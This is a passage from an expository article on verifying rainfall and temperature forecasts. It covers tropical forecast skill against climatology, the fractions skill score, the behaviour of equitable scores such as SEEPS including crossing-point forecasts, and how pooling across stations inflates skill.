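In 2020, Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues extended the comparison to all longitudes between 30°S and 30°N in *Skill of Global Raw and Postprocessed Ensemble Predictions of Rainfall in the Tropics*. They tested the European ensemble for 2009–2017 and the Canadian one for 2009–2016 against TRMM data in boxes of 1°, about 110 km wide. The reference again used past records, from 1998–2017 but excluding the year being forecast. For each box, they used records from a window of 5 to 40 days either side of the forecast date, choosing the length that gave the reference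 its best score.

The table shows the percentage of land boxes where one-day forecasts beat the reference, before and after correction with EMOS. "Heavy rain" means more than 20 mm in a day.

| | Rain or no rain | Amount (CRPS) | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All tropical land** | | | |
| European | 49 → 87 | 60 → 97 | 44 → 76 |
| Canadian | 53 → 82 | 62 → 88 | 50 → 67 |
| **Tropical Africa** | | | |
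| European | 24 → 74 | 19 → 97 | 17 → 82 |
| Canadian | 46 → 60 | 46 → 84 | 24 → 65 |
| **Tropical Asia** | | | |
| European | 30 → 87 | 81 → 100 | 80 → 99 |
| Canadian | 57 → 78 | 88 → 99 | 71 → 95 |
| **Arid North Africa** | | | |
| European | 68 → 91 | 46 → 91 | 22 → 29 |
| Canadian | 46 → 84 | 17 → 65 | 20 → 16 |
| **Arid Australia** | | | |
| European | 98 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 83 → 96 |
| Canadian | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 87 → 95 |

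In tropical Asia, the uncorrected European ensemble beat past records in only 30% of boxes at predicting whether it would rain, but in 81% at predicting how much. False drizzle probably explains much of the difference. In arid North Africa, the ensemble beat past records more often on whether it would rain (68% of boxes) than on amount (46%) or heavy rain (22%).

For tropical land as a whole, the Canadian ensemble scored better than the European one on all three measures before correction, but worse on all three afterward. The Canadian ensemble's uncorrected probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. The European ensemble contained more useful information about the coming weather, which showed in the scores after correction.

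A box with a skill of 0.1% adds as much to these percentages as a box with a skill of 30%. A model with 1% skill in 97 boxes out of 100 would rank above one with 20% skill in 80 boxes and −1% in the rest. This matters most in tropical Africa, where the corrected European forecasts of rainfall amount beat past records in 97% of boxes, but mostly by a tiny margin. Vogel and colleagues concluded that past records were still the best and easiest forecast to use in large parts of the region.

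These results apply to the model versions that the researchers tested. In January 2010, ECMWF reduced the grid spacing of its ensemble from 50 to 32 km, and in November it improved how the model represented clouds. The uncorrected forecasts of rainfall amount had negative skill in eight of the ten climate regions in 2009, but positive skill in most regions by 2011. Newer systems need their own tests, including the AI models covered in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts Over Africa* (2026).

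### Forecasting from rain farther east

Past records are a weak reference in one respect because they leave out current weather. Members of the same research group found that forecasts using only rainfall from the two preceding days beat both past records and the global models.

The method works because many rain systems in the region travel west, along with weather disturbances called African easterly waves. At Niamey, the capital of Niger, it rains on about half of the days from July to September. The best places to check for signs of coming rain are about 900 km east of the city one day before and about 1,000 km farther east two days before. The chance of rain in Niamey falls to 37% if both places were dry on those days and rises to 81% if both had strong rain.

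For each 1° box, the researchers searched the satellite record for the places whose earlier rain had the strongest positive and negative correlations with local rain. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, then combined the rain amounts at those places with the time of year. They fitted the regression to other years and tested it on July to September of 2011–2017. Its average skill by the Brier score was about 6% against past records and 4% against the corrected European ensemble. The corrected ensemble was better in the northern Sahel, where weather from the middle latitudes has more influence.

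The regression is a form of persistence that uses yesterday's weather in another place. If it were the reference, the corrected European forecasts would have negative skill on average. Murphy advised using the most accurate simple method as the reference, which would favour the regression. But finding the right places requires about two decades of satellite data and a search across the region, so whether the method is still simple is debatable.

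### A neural network

In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation*, Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on maps of rain from the previous three days and of other conditions, such as moisture and temperature, just before the forecast period. The network predicts one rainfall amount for each 1° box. A second step turns that amount into a probability distribution, based on how much rain fell after similar past predictions.

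The method was tested on 2011–2019, each time after training only on earlier years. It clearly beat past records, the European forecasts with and without correction, and the regression models. In the main monsoon season, its skill relative to past records reached 40% for whether it would rain and 30% for the amount in the places where it did best. Averaging its forecasts with the corrected European ones improved them slightly more.

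These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Walz and colleagues used a different satellite dataset and a weaker reference. They pooled all past days in the same calendar month, so their reference forecast was the same for 1 September and 30 September, even though the monsoon retreats during the month. Suppose the chance of rain falls steadily from 60% to 30% over the month. A climatology that followed the decline would have a Brier score of 0.240, compared with 0.2475 for a constant forecast of 45%. That is a skill of 3%, so the weaker reference could explain only a small part of a 40% gain.

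The comparison with the corrected European forecasts doesn't depend on the reference, because all methods forecast the same days in the same boxes. Unexpectedly, correcting ECMWF's single high-resolution run gave better forecasts than correcting its whole ensemble, which takes far more computing.

The choice of score also changed which year had the best forecasts in this test. For the regression models in the main monsoon season, 2017 was best by the Brier score for rain or no rain, but 2013 was best by the CRPS for amount. The CRPS is in millimetres, so it tends to be lowest in dry years, when errors in the amount are usually smaller.

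The network is not yet an operational service. Its inputs included carefully processed weather data that are not available in real time. Walz and colleagues expected that replacing the data on conditions other than rainfall would make little difference, but they had not tested the version of the satellite rainfall data that is released sooner.

### Predictability at different scales

All these tests ask how well forecasts do at a fixed place a few days ahead. Keane, Parker and Dunn-Sigouin (2025), in *Mid-latitude versus tropical scales of predictability and their implications for forecasting*, varied both the size of the area and the lead time. They compared tropical Africa with a region covering most of Europe and the northern edge of Africa, using the fractions skill score, which gives credit for storms in nearly the right place. It takes four steps:

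1. Choose a threshold and mark every grid box where rain exceeds it, in the forecast and in the observations.
2. Around each box, draw a square neighbourhood and calculate the fraction of marked boxes in it. Call this F for the forecast and O for the observations.
3. Add up (F − O)² over all boxes, and divide by the sum of F² + O².
4. Subtract the result from 1. A perfect forecast scores 1.

Suppose a storm hits box 5 in a single row of boxes, but the forecast puts it in box 6. With no neighbourhood, the sum of squared differences and the sum of squares are both 2, so the score is 0. With neighbourhoods of three boxes, the two storms overlap, and the score is 1 − (2/9)/(6/9) = 0.67. With five boxes, it is 0.80.

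Mean squared error penalizes the same forecast twice, once for the storm that did not come and once for the storm that the forecast missed. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Leaving the storm out of the forecast would have halved the error.

Keane and colleagues tested two British systems, ECMWF's physics-based model, and two AI models, FuXi and GraphCast. In every system, scores were better for the European region up to lead times of 5–7 days and better for tropical Africa after that. The tropics also did relatively better over larger areas, although lead time mattered more than area.

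A high fractions skill score does not mean that a forecast beats past records, despite the name. As Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, points out, its reference comes from the forecast itself and not from climatology. Even a random forecast gets a high score if the neighbourhoods are large enough. If each box independently has a chance f of exceeding the threshold and a neighbourhood has N boxes, a random forecast scores about

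Nf ÷ (Nf + 1 − f).

With a threshold that 10% of days exceed, the score is 0.10 for single boxes, 0.74 for 25 boxes and 0.99 for 625. Real rain comes in clusters, so the score would rise more slowly.

The score can also reward forecasting too many events. Suppose the correlation between F and O is 0.5 and each has a standard deviation equal to the average of O. By Antonio's formula, a forecast with the right number of events scores 0.75, while one with 30% too many scores 0.77. Keane and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting separate thresholds for forecasts and observations, such as the amount that each exceeds on 10% of days. This also removes most of the effect of a model being too wet, which had greatly worsened the uncorrected ensembles' results in the earlier tests.

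Regular seasons can raise the score too. India had surprisingly high scores, perhaps because a model could do well by forecasting heavy rain in the monsoon and little at other times. When Keane and colleagues let the threshold change with the season, India's scores fell sharply, but scores in the tropics still overtook those in the middle latitudes at longer lead times. They found a similar crossover, after about 7 days, for errors in winds about 5.5 km up. That test used a measure on which a random forecast does equally badly at all scales, so the crossover is unlikely to be caused by the choice of the fractions skill score.

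Keane and colleagues attribute the pattern to the atmosphere itself. Large rotating weather systems dominate the middle latitudes, and models can follow them for days. Tropical rain comes mostly from storms that develop within hours, but slow changes in the ocean make average conditions over large areas easier to predict.

Sparse weather observations in Africa may be another reason for the poor short-range forecasts, because a model needs to start from an accurate picture of the current weather. But when a field campaign in 2006 collected many extra observations in West Africa, their benefit to ECMWF's forecasts disappeared after 24 hours. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, rain forecasts are also worse in summer, when there are more thunderstorms, than in winter, although the number of weather stations hardly changes.

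It is less clear how much better the short-range forecasts could get. Keane and colleagues consider the agreement between physics-based and AI models strong evidence of a fundamental difference between the regions. But they note that the AI models learned from analyses that physics-based models had helped to produce, so the two kinds of model could share some weaknesses. The neural network of Walz and colleagues learned mainly from satellite rainfall, and its large gains one day ahead suggest that the global models had been missing predictable rain.

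## One rain system in nine climates: scores that contain the local climate

Equitable scores, such as the Peirce score, base their penalties on the local climate, so they penalise the same miss more heavily in one place than in another. Meteorologists use SEEPS, a three-category relative of the Peirce score, to test rainfall forecasts from both physics-based and AI models. In August 2026, Taggart and Loveday of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology showed that such a score can favour "heavy rain" in one place and "dry" in another, even when the forecaster expects the same weather in both.

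### Why meteorologists wanted equitable scores

Gandin and Murphy argued for equitable scores in 1992. They were concerned about long-range forecasts with three categories, such as a month with below-normal, near-normal or above-normal rain. An obvious scoring rule gives a penalty of 0 for the right category, 1 for a neighbouring category and 2 for the opposite one. "Near normal" is a safe choice under this rule because its penalty is never more than 1. If a forecaster believes the chances are 25% below, 30% near and 45% above normal, "near normal" has an expected penalty of 0.70 and "above normal" has 0.80. In a passage that Taggart and Loveday quote, Gandin and Murphy objected that such a rule "encourages forecasters to predict the near-normal event more often than it occurs".

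A score is equitable if it gives all constant forecasts, and all random ones, the same expected score. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) gives the clearest argument for this property. Without it, a score can rank someone who guesses above someone who knows something about the weather. Suppose it rains on 70% of days. One forecaster says "rain" on only 10% of days, and it rains on all of them. She is also right on the dry days, so 40% of her forecasts are correct. A guesser who says "rain" at random on 90% of days gets 66% correct. The Peirce score, which is equitable, gives the forecaster 0.14 and the guesser 0.

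The guesser could still be more useful to someone who loses equally from both kinds of error. Taggart and Loveday therefore say that an equitable score treats alike all forecasts with no discrimination, meaning forecasts that are unrelated to the coming weather. They reject the usual description, that it treats all unskilful forecasts alike, because some forecasts with no discrimination are better than others. Where rain falls on 70% of days, for example, "always rain" is a better constant forecast than "never rain". Taggart and Loveday suggest that the best constant forecast may be a more meaningful baseline.

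### How SEEPS works

Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2010), in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*, developed SEEPS at ECMWF. They wanted one number that would cover both dry weather and the amount of rain, and that they could combine across climates. The name stands for "stable equitable error in probability space". The calculation has four steps:

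1. Count a day as dry if it has no more than 0.2 mm of rain.
2. Divide the wet days into light and heavy, using the station's own records for that month, so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain.
3. Treat the forecast as two yes-or-no forecasts, one of any rain and one of heavy rain. For each, a miss costs 1 divided by the usual probability of the event, and a false alarm costs 1 divided by the usual probability that the event does not happen.
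4. Average the two penalties.

At an example site, half of the days are dry, a third have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain. If the forecast is "dry" and heavy rain falls, the penalty is 4, the average of 2 for missing the rain and 6 for missing the heavy rain. If light rain falls, the penalty is 1. Someone who always forecasts "dry" therefore averages 1 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/6 = 1. "Always light" and "always heavy" also average 1, and a perfect forecaster gets 0.

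The penalties change a great deal with the climate:

| Forecast, then observed | 10% of days dry | 50% of days dry | 85% of days dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, then light | 0.56 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| Dry, then heavy | 2.22 | 4.00 | 13.33 |
| Light, then dry | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Light, then heavy | 1.67 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| Heavy, then dry | 5.71 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| Heavy, then light | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

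The largest penalty in the wet climate is for forecasting heavy rain on a dry day, while in the dry climate it is for forecasting a dry day when heavy rain falls. Rodwell and colleagues use the score only where 10–85% of days are dry, because some penalties become extreme outside that range.

In December 2008, ECMWF's model predicted drizzle over large parts of northern Europe that stayed dry. The region is usually wet in December, so SEEPS penalised the false drizzle heavily. In August 2008, the model missed heavy rain in north-eastern Europe and put rain too far south. August is drier, so SEEPS penalised the missed rain more than the false alarms.

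An older score by Gerrity ranks two forecasters in the same order as SEEPS when they predict the same days. It gives more points for correct forecasts of rarer categories. Where 80% of days are dry and 7% have heavy rain, a correct forecast of heavy rain scores 9 points and a correct forecast of a dry day scores 0.16. Even a perfect forecaster's average therefore depends on how many days of heavy rain occur. SEEPS avoids this by giving every correct forecast a penalty of 0, which makes it easier to detect gradual improvement in a model that is already fairly good.

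ECMWF added SEEPS to its main published measures. Rodwell (2011), in *Developments in precipitation verification*, reports that forecasts for the tropics were worse than those for higher latitudes by the equivalent of about four days of lead time. Because constant forecasts get the same expected score in both regions, differences in the strength of the climatological reference do not explain this gap.

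### The same forecast in nine climates

In the thought experiment by Taggart and Loveday, a weather system with showers crosses a continent and passes over nine places. The forecaster gives each place a 65% chance of rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The forecast distribution has a mean of 2.9 mm and a median of 2.5 mm. Only the local climates differ. On an ordinary day, the chance of rain is 10% at the driest place and 90% at the wettest.

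In all nine climates, forecasting the mean, 2.9 mm, gives the lowest expected squared error, and forecasting 2.5 mm gives the lowest expected absolute error. The table shows the best forecasts under two equitable scores. Taggart and Loveday report the first and last amounts, and the others follow from their formulas.

| Chance of rain on an ordinary day | Best single amount | Best category under SEEPS |
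|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6 mm | Heavy |
| 20% | 9.4 mm | Heavy |
| 30% | 7.9 mm | Heavy |
| 40% | 6.7 mm | Heavy |
| 50% | 5.7 mm | Light |
| 60% | 4.8 mm | Light |
| 70% | 3.9 mm | Dry |
| 80% | 0 mm | Dry |
| 90% | 0 mm | Dry |

(The driest place has about 91% dry days, so in practice SEEPS would leave it out. The next three are within its range and still favour "heavy".)

The score behind the middle column replaces each amount of rain with its rank in the local records. Let G(x) be the share of ordinary days with x mm or less. If the forecast is too low, the penalty is

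G(observed)² − G(forecast)²,

and if the forecast is too high, it is

(1 − G(observed))² − (1 − G(forecast))².

At the driest place, G is 0.90 for 0 mm and 0.989 for 11.6 mm. The penalty is 0.17 for forecasting 0 mm on a day with 11.6 mm, and 0.01 for forecasting 11.6 mm on a dry day. Because the penalty for a miss is 17 times that for a false alarm, forecasting far more rain than is likely to fall improves the average score.

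### Crossing points

The best forecast under these scores is the amount at which the day stops being wetter than usual. At the driest place, the forecaster thinks that more than 5 mm is much likelier than on an ordinary day:

| Chance of more than | In the forecast | Ordinary day, driest place | Ordinary day, wettest place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 65% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 mm | 23% | 3.5% | 38% |
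| 11.6 mm | 1.1% | 1.1% | 15% |

The two chances are equal at 11.6 mm, and above that the forecast chance is smaller. At the wettest place, every amount is less likely than usual, so the best forecast is 0 mm, even though the forecaster thinks it will probably rain.

To see why, treat a forecast of an amount as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each threshold z. Let F(z) be the forecaster's probability that no more than z will fall, and G(z) the climatological one. At each threshold, an equitable score of this kind follows the same base-rate rule as the Peirce score did for Finley's tornadoes. It pays to forecast more than z if

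F(z) < G(z),

which means that the forecaster thinks more than z is likelier than usual.

The forecaster should therefore keep raising the forecast while F is below G and stop where F rises above it. Taggart and Loveday call this a crossing point: x is a crossing point if F(z) ≤ G(z) for every z below x and F(z) ≥ G(z) for every z from x upward. They prove that if there is only one crossing point, it is the best forecast for a family of equitable scores, including the Peirce, Gerrity and SEEPS scores. For scores that use categories, any amount in the same category as the crossing point is an equally good forecast.

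When the two curves cross more than once, the best forecast is at one of the crossings, and the weight the score gives to each threshold determines which one. This happens at the place where it rains on 70% of ordinary days. Both completely dry weather and a moderate amount of rain are slightly more likely than usual there. The best forecast is 3.9 mm under the rank-based score and "dry" under SEEPS, although both scores are equitable.

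Equitability alone does not guarantee this result. Taggart and Loveday found that the best forecast under one equitable score, a categorical version of LEPS, is not always a crossing point. For example, if three categories are equally common and the forecast gives them probabilities of 5%, 65% and 30%, the best forecast is the middle category under the Gerrity score but the top category under the LEPS version, even though the top category is less than half as likely.

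### Dry, light or heavy

The result does not depend on using millimetres. In another example, Taggart and Loveday fix the probabilities of the categories themselves, at 40% for dry, 50% for light and 10% for heavy. The table gives the expected SEEPS penalty of each forecast in three climates.

| Forecast | 30% of days dry | 50% of days dry | 80% of days dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | **0.64** | 0.90 | 2.25 |
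| Light | 0.88 | **0.70** | 1.00 |
| Heavy | 1.25 | 0.94 | **0.73** |

In the driest of these climates, heavy rain falls on 6.7% of days, so a 10% chance is higher than normal. "Heavy" is therefore the best forecast, although it will be wrong nine times out of ten. In the wettest climate, "dry" is the best forecast because dry weather is more likely than its usual 30%.

"Light" is best only when neither of the other categories is more likely than usual. If both are, the forecaster divides each one's increase in probability by p(1 − p), where p is that category's usual probability, and chooses the category with the larger result. Suppose the usual chances are 70% dry, 20% light and 10% heavy. The best choice is "heavy" if the forecast probabilities are 75%, 5% and 20%, but "dry" if they are 75%, 14% and 11%, even though the chance of dry weather is the same in both cases.

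### Are the forecasts as varied as the weather?

One argument for equitable scores is that they stop forecasters from playing safe. Rodwell and colleagues wrote that equitability encourages forecasts to have the same distribution as the observations, and they chose the SEEPS penalties partly for this reason. Suppose a model calls every heavy-rain day "light" but is otherwise perfect. If heavy rain has probability p, each of those days adds a penalty of 1/(2p), so the average penalty is p × 1/(2p) = 0.5. The same is true of a model that never predicts dry weather. In any climate, a model that never predicts one of these two categories loses at least half of the possible skill.

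This deters a model from ignoring a category, but the best forecasts may still not predict each category as often as it occurs. Taggart and Loveday tested this in a second experiment. Each day's value is the sum of a part that the forecaster knows and a random part that nobody can predict. Both parts follow bell curves, and the forecaster's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The standard deviation of the known part is half that of the random part in the hard case and twice that in the easy case.

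The crossing point exaggerates the forecaster's expectation. If the overall standard deviation is s and the random part has standard deviation u, the best forecast is

normal value + (expected departure from normal) × s/(s − u).

The multiplier is 1.8 in the easy case and 9.5 in the hard case, where a forecaster who expects 1 unit above normal should forecast 9.5 units above. The less the forecaster knows, the larger the exaggeration. Under squared error, by contrast, the best forecast is the mean, which stays close to normal when little is predictable.

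The table compares the frequencies, calculated from their formulas. In the last three rows, the categories have unequal frequencies similar to those SEEPS uses for rain.

| | Hard to predict | Easy to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard deviation** | | |
| Observations | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Forecasts of the mean | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Crossing-point forecasts | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| **Share in the middle of three equal categories** | | |
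| Observations | 33% | 33% |
| Forecasts of the mean | 66% | 37% |
| Crossing-point forecasts | 8% | 21% |
| **Share in a rare top category** | | |
| Observations | 11% | 11% |
| Forecasts of the mean | 0.4% | 9% |
| Crossing-point forecasts | 39% | 23% |

Gandin and Murphy were right that the ordinary rule produces too many near-normal forecasts when the weather is hard to predict. The equitable score produces too few, though in this one comparison it comes somewhat closer to the observed share. The mean almost never reaches the top category, which is a serious fault in a warning, but the crossing point reaches it more than three times too often. When the weather is easy to predict, the mean comes closer on all three measures.

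Supporters also say that forecasters cannot "hedge" SEEPS, but Rodwell and colleagues proved only a limited version of this. If someone relabels a random share of a model's "dry" forecasts as "light", the score improves only if dry weather followed those "dry" forecasts less often than it occurs in general. Random relabelling therefore doesn't help a reasonably good model. But a developer who knows the local climates can choose which forecasts to change. Taggart and Loveday point out that SEEPS rewards a model that handles the movement of weather systems well but produces too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

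### Equitable scores for probabilities

A forecaster who could give the full distribution would not have to choose between 0 and 11.6 mm. But Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, proved that no score for probabilities can be both equitable and proper if it averages smooth penalties over separate yes-or-no forecasts. Let the penalty for a forecast p be S₁(p) if it rains and S₀(p) if it stays dry, and let b be the base rate. An equitable score gives every constant forecast the same expected score, which requires the slope of S₀ divided by the slope of S₁ to be −b/(1 − b) for every p. A proper score gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe, which requires the same ratio to be −p/(1 − p), and this changes with p.

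Taggart and Loveday avoided the proof's conclusion by using a penalty that jumps when the forecast crosses the base rate, b. If the forecast is above b and the day is dry, the penalty is b. If the forecast is at or below b and it rains, the penalty is 1 − b. Otherwise there is no penalty. Where rain falls on 70% of days, any constant forecast above 70% receives a penalty of 0.7 on 30% of days, and any other constant forecast receives a penalty of 0.3 on 70% of days. Both average 0.21, so the score is equitable. It is also proper, but not strictly proper.

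However, it hardly uses the probability. Forecasts of 71% and 99% always get the same score. The related score for whole distributions has the same weakness. Suppose a place has an average maximum temperature of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and the forecaster expects 28 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. Stating a standard deviation of 1 °C or 9 °C instead would not change the expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson considered propriety the more fundamental property for probability forecasts. They thought equitability was largely irrelevant to those forecasts but still highly relevant to forecasts of a single value or category. The new scores satisfy both definitions, but they give a forecaster little reason to get the probabilities right.

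### The alternatives

Taggart and Loveday recommend deciding what a single forecast should represent, and then using a score that rewards it. For rain, they make a case for the mean. The mean rainfall for a week is the sum of the daily means, and means also add up across areas within a river basin. Medians don't. If each day has an independent 40% chance of rain, every daily median is 0 mm, but the chance of a completely dry week is only about 3%, so the weekly median is above 0 mm.

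Squared error rewards the mean, but a few very wet days can dominate the average. Taggart and Loveday therefore suggest another score based on a smooth curve G fitted to the local records:

G(forecast) − G(observed) + g(forecast) × (observed − forecast),

where g is the slope of G. It limits the effect of extreme days, and with a suitable curve the best forecast is still the mean. So a score can contain the local climate without making the best forecast depend on it.

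For categorical forecasts, they recommend a family of scores called FIRM, which Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths introduced in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021). The user chooses how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that ratio applies everywhere. If a miss is four times as bad, the forecaster should warn whenever the probability exceeds 20%, whether in a desert or a rainforest. If the two are equally bad, the best category is the one that contains the median. In the nine-climate experiment, that category is "light" at every place.

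With equal weights for the two boundaries, the penalties are, up to a constant factor, the 0, 1 and 2 that Gandin and Murphy had rejected. Their complaint about too many near-normal forecasts still applies. The user can respond by penalizing misses more heavily than false alarms, but has to justify the ratio.

*A scoring framework* also objects to the Gerrity score on practical grounds. When evaluators calculate its penalties from how often each category occurs during the test, forecasters have to predict those frequencies too, and the best threshold keeps changing. Using records from a fixed earlier period, as SEEPS does, avoids this, but the score is then only approximately equitable if the climate changes.

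### When an equitable score is suitable

An equitable score suits a forecast meant to show how unusual the weather could be for the place. At the driest of the nine places, more than 11.6 mm falls on about one ordinary day in 90. A forecast of 11.6 mm is much too high as an estimate of tomorrow's rain, but as an alert it means that the chance of exceeding every smaller amount is above normal. Ben Bouallegue (2024), in *Forecasting extreme events with the crossing-point forecast*, describes such a forecast from ECMWF, which conveys "a sense of a 'probabilistic worst-case scenario'" and can also be expressed as a return period, such as once in 90 days.

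Ben Bouallegue and Taillardat (2025), in *The crossing-point quantile*, argue that such forecasts give the best Peirce score for any event of interest, and so should suit some users better than other single-number forecasts. These users have a cost-loss ratio equal to the local frequency of the event. A dry city with small drains may come close, because it may flood after rain that would cause little trouble in a wet city, which gives it reason to act on a lower probability. But its cost-loss ratio need not equal the local frequency exactly, and a farmer deciding whether to irrigate needs a realistic rainfall amount.

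SEEPS can also help diagnose faults in a model, as ECMWF did with its excessive drizzle, or track the model's progress over the years. This is safest when developers are not adjusting the model to improve its SEEPS score. If they are, the score can rise because the forecasts have moved towards the crossing points, without containing any better information about the weather.

Such forecasts are also easy to misread on a map. A reader who sees 11.6 mm in one place and 0 mm in another would expect more rain in the first, although the forecaster expects the same in both. To interpret the map correctly, the reader would need the local rainfall records for every point on it.

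## Averaging skill over stations with different climates

A weather service usually wants one number for its whole network of stations. It can average the stations' results in several ways, and the choice can change which forecasting method scores best.

In this invented example, two methods forecast temperature every day at a tropical station and a mid-latitude one. Persistence is the reference, and it does much better in the tropics, where temperature changes little from day to day.

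| | Persistence | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean squared error (°C²)** | | | |
| Tropical station | 1 | **0.5** | 0.9 |
| Mid-latitude station | 25 | 15 | **10** |
| Both stations pooled | 13 | 7.75 | **5.45** |
| **Skill against persistence** | | | |
| Tropical station | – | **50%** | 10% |
| Mid-latitude station | – | 40% | **60%** |
| From the pooled errors | – | 40% | **58%** |
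| Average of the two stations | – | **45%** | 35% |

B has the smaller pooled error and the higher skill calculated from the pooled errors, but A has the higher average of the skills calculated for each station.

The two skill figures differ only in their weights. If persistence has errors R₁ and R₂ at the two stations, then

pooled skill = (R₁ × skill₁ + R₂ × skill₂) ÷ (R₁ + R₂).

The mid-latitude station therefore counts 25 times as much as the tropical one. For A, the formula gives (1 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.4) ÷ 26 = 0.40. The plain average counts both stations equally. A would have the highest weighted average skill score whenever the tropical station got more than a third of the weight.

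Pooled error measures how far off the forecasts were over all cases. It suits an electricity company that serves both places and loses the same amount from a given error in either. Average skill measures how much of the local reference error the method removed at a typical station. It suits users whose losses depend on how large an error is by local standards, such as farmers whose crops tolerate only the usual range of temperatures.

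A service that can run both methods can use A in the tropics and B in the middle latitudes, an option that the averages alone don't reveal. The pooled error is then 5.25 and the average skill is 55%, both better than with either method alone.

### Weights in scores for probabilities

The Brier score has similar built-in weights. If an event has probability p, climatology's long-run Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.0475 for one that happens 5% of the time. Mason (2008) points out that forecasters easily get low Brier scores for very rare or very common events, because they soon learn to give probabilities near 0 or 1.

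*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) examines what happens when evaluators combine places with different climates. Slides presenting the work give a small example in which the forecast chance of more than 5 mm of rain is 5% at two places, and both get less. Climatology gives 5% at the first place and 25% at the second, so the skill scores are 0 and 0.96. Their average is 0.48, but the pooled skill score, computed from the combined squared errors, is 0.92. Pooling gives the second place 25 times the weight because climatology's squared error is 25 times as large there (0.0625 against 0.0025).

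The effect also appears in real forecasts. Hamill and Whitaker (2006) tested winter forecasts of more than 25 mm of rain in a day across the United States. The pooled Brier skill score was about 0.27, but far less than half of the map scored that high. The difference arose because wet places had more weight in the pooled score, not because of an error in the reference forecast, which used the correct climatology for each place and time of year.

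Scores for whole distributions can have the same property. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) explains that the CRPS penalizes errors more where the uncertainty is larger, because it is in the units of the forecast. If the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, forecasting one twice as wide adds 0.09 to the expected CRPS. If the standard deviation is 5 °C, it adds 0.46. The logarithmic score increases by 0.32 on average in both cases. According to *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023), an average of proper scores over several locations is still proper, but a score that depends on scale implicitly gives some locations more importance than others.

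### Skill from knowing the climate

Pooling can also make forecasts look skilful when they contain no information about the coming weather. Hamill and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast anything beyond the local climate. Temperatures on each island follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

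Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island. For the Brier score, they made each forecast from an ensemble of 100 random draws from the local climate. For the equitable threat score, the modern name for Gilbert's ratio of success, they used a single random draw as a yes-or-no forecast. Both kinds of forecast should have zero skill. The table gives the approximate long-run scores that follow from their setup when an evaluator pools the islands.

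| Distance of each average from zero | Chance of the event on the two islands | Brier skill score | Equitable threat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% and 31% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 84% and 16% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 98% and 2% | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The pooled climatology is always 50%, so the reference forecast has a Brier score of 0.25. When the chances are 84% and 16%, someone who forecasts the local chance every day scores 0.133. The resulting skill of 1 − 0.133/0.25 = 0.47 comes entirely from knowing which island is warmer.

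This inflation makes real differences harder to see. In the last row, a model that removed 30% of the local climatology's error on both islands would have a pooled skill of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the local climatology. The model would still rank first, but its lead would appear to be 3 percentage points instead of 30.

One could defend the pooled scores as correct measures of skill against a climatology that covers both islands. Hamill and Juras accept in their slides that people can calculate skill this way, but say that they shouldn't, because it leads to false conclusions about the forecasts. Whether to pool the scores depends partly on who uses the forecasts. A forecast that one island is usually warm could help a visitor unfamiliar with the islands, but the residents already know this.

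The same thing can happen when an evaluator combines periods instead of places. Hydrologists often use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a skill score based on mean squared error, with the average of the observations as the reference. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *The divide and measure nonconformity*, describe a river model that scored 0.77 in one period, 0.75 during a large flood that followed, and 0.80 for the two periods together. The overall average flow was a worse guess for each period than that period's own average, so the reference became easier to beat. They show that the overall score can be higher than the score for every part, but never lower than the lowest one. They propose calculating the reference error once, from a fixed period, and using it for every part.

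### The effect on US rainfall forecasts

In a second island experiment, Hamill and Juras gave one island worthless forecasts and the other good ones, with a correlation of 0.9 between forecast and observation. The event was a temperature above 2, and the average temperature on both islands was 0. When temperatures varied equally on both islands, the equitable threat scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19, close to their average.

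They then made temperatures on the second island vary three times as much, which raised the event's frequency there from 3% to 26%. The second island's score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score to 0.50, although the average of the two islands' scores was only 0.27. Nearly all the hits now came from the second island, so the useless forecasts on the first hardly affected the pooled score.

Hamill and Juras found a similar gap in forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States, for January and February of 1979–2003. The equitable threat score was 0.415 when they put all the forecasts into one table, but about 0.28 when they divided the grid points into six groups by how often such rain fell, scored each group separately and averaged the scores, weighted by the number of grid points in each group. The forecasts scored best in the south-east and along the west coast, where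 such rain is common, and those places dominated the single table.

### Remedies and their side effects

Hamill and Juras suggest several ways to avoid these problems:

- Use the local climatology as the reference and still pool the errors. For the Brier skill score, this removes the false skill in the first island experiment, but places with more uncertain weather still get more weight.
- Calculate skill separately for each group of places or seasons with a similar climate, and then average the skill scores by the number of forecasts. This fixes both problems.
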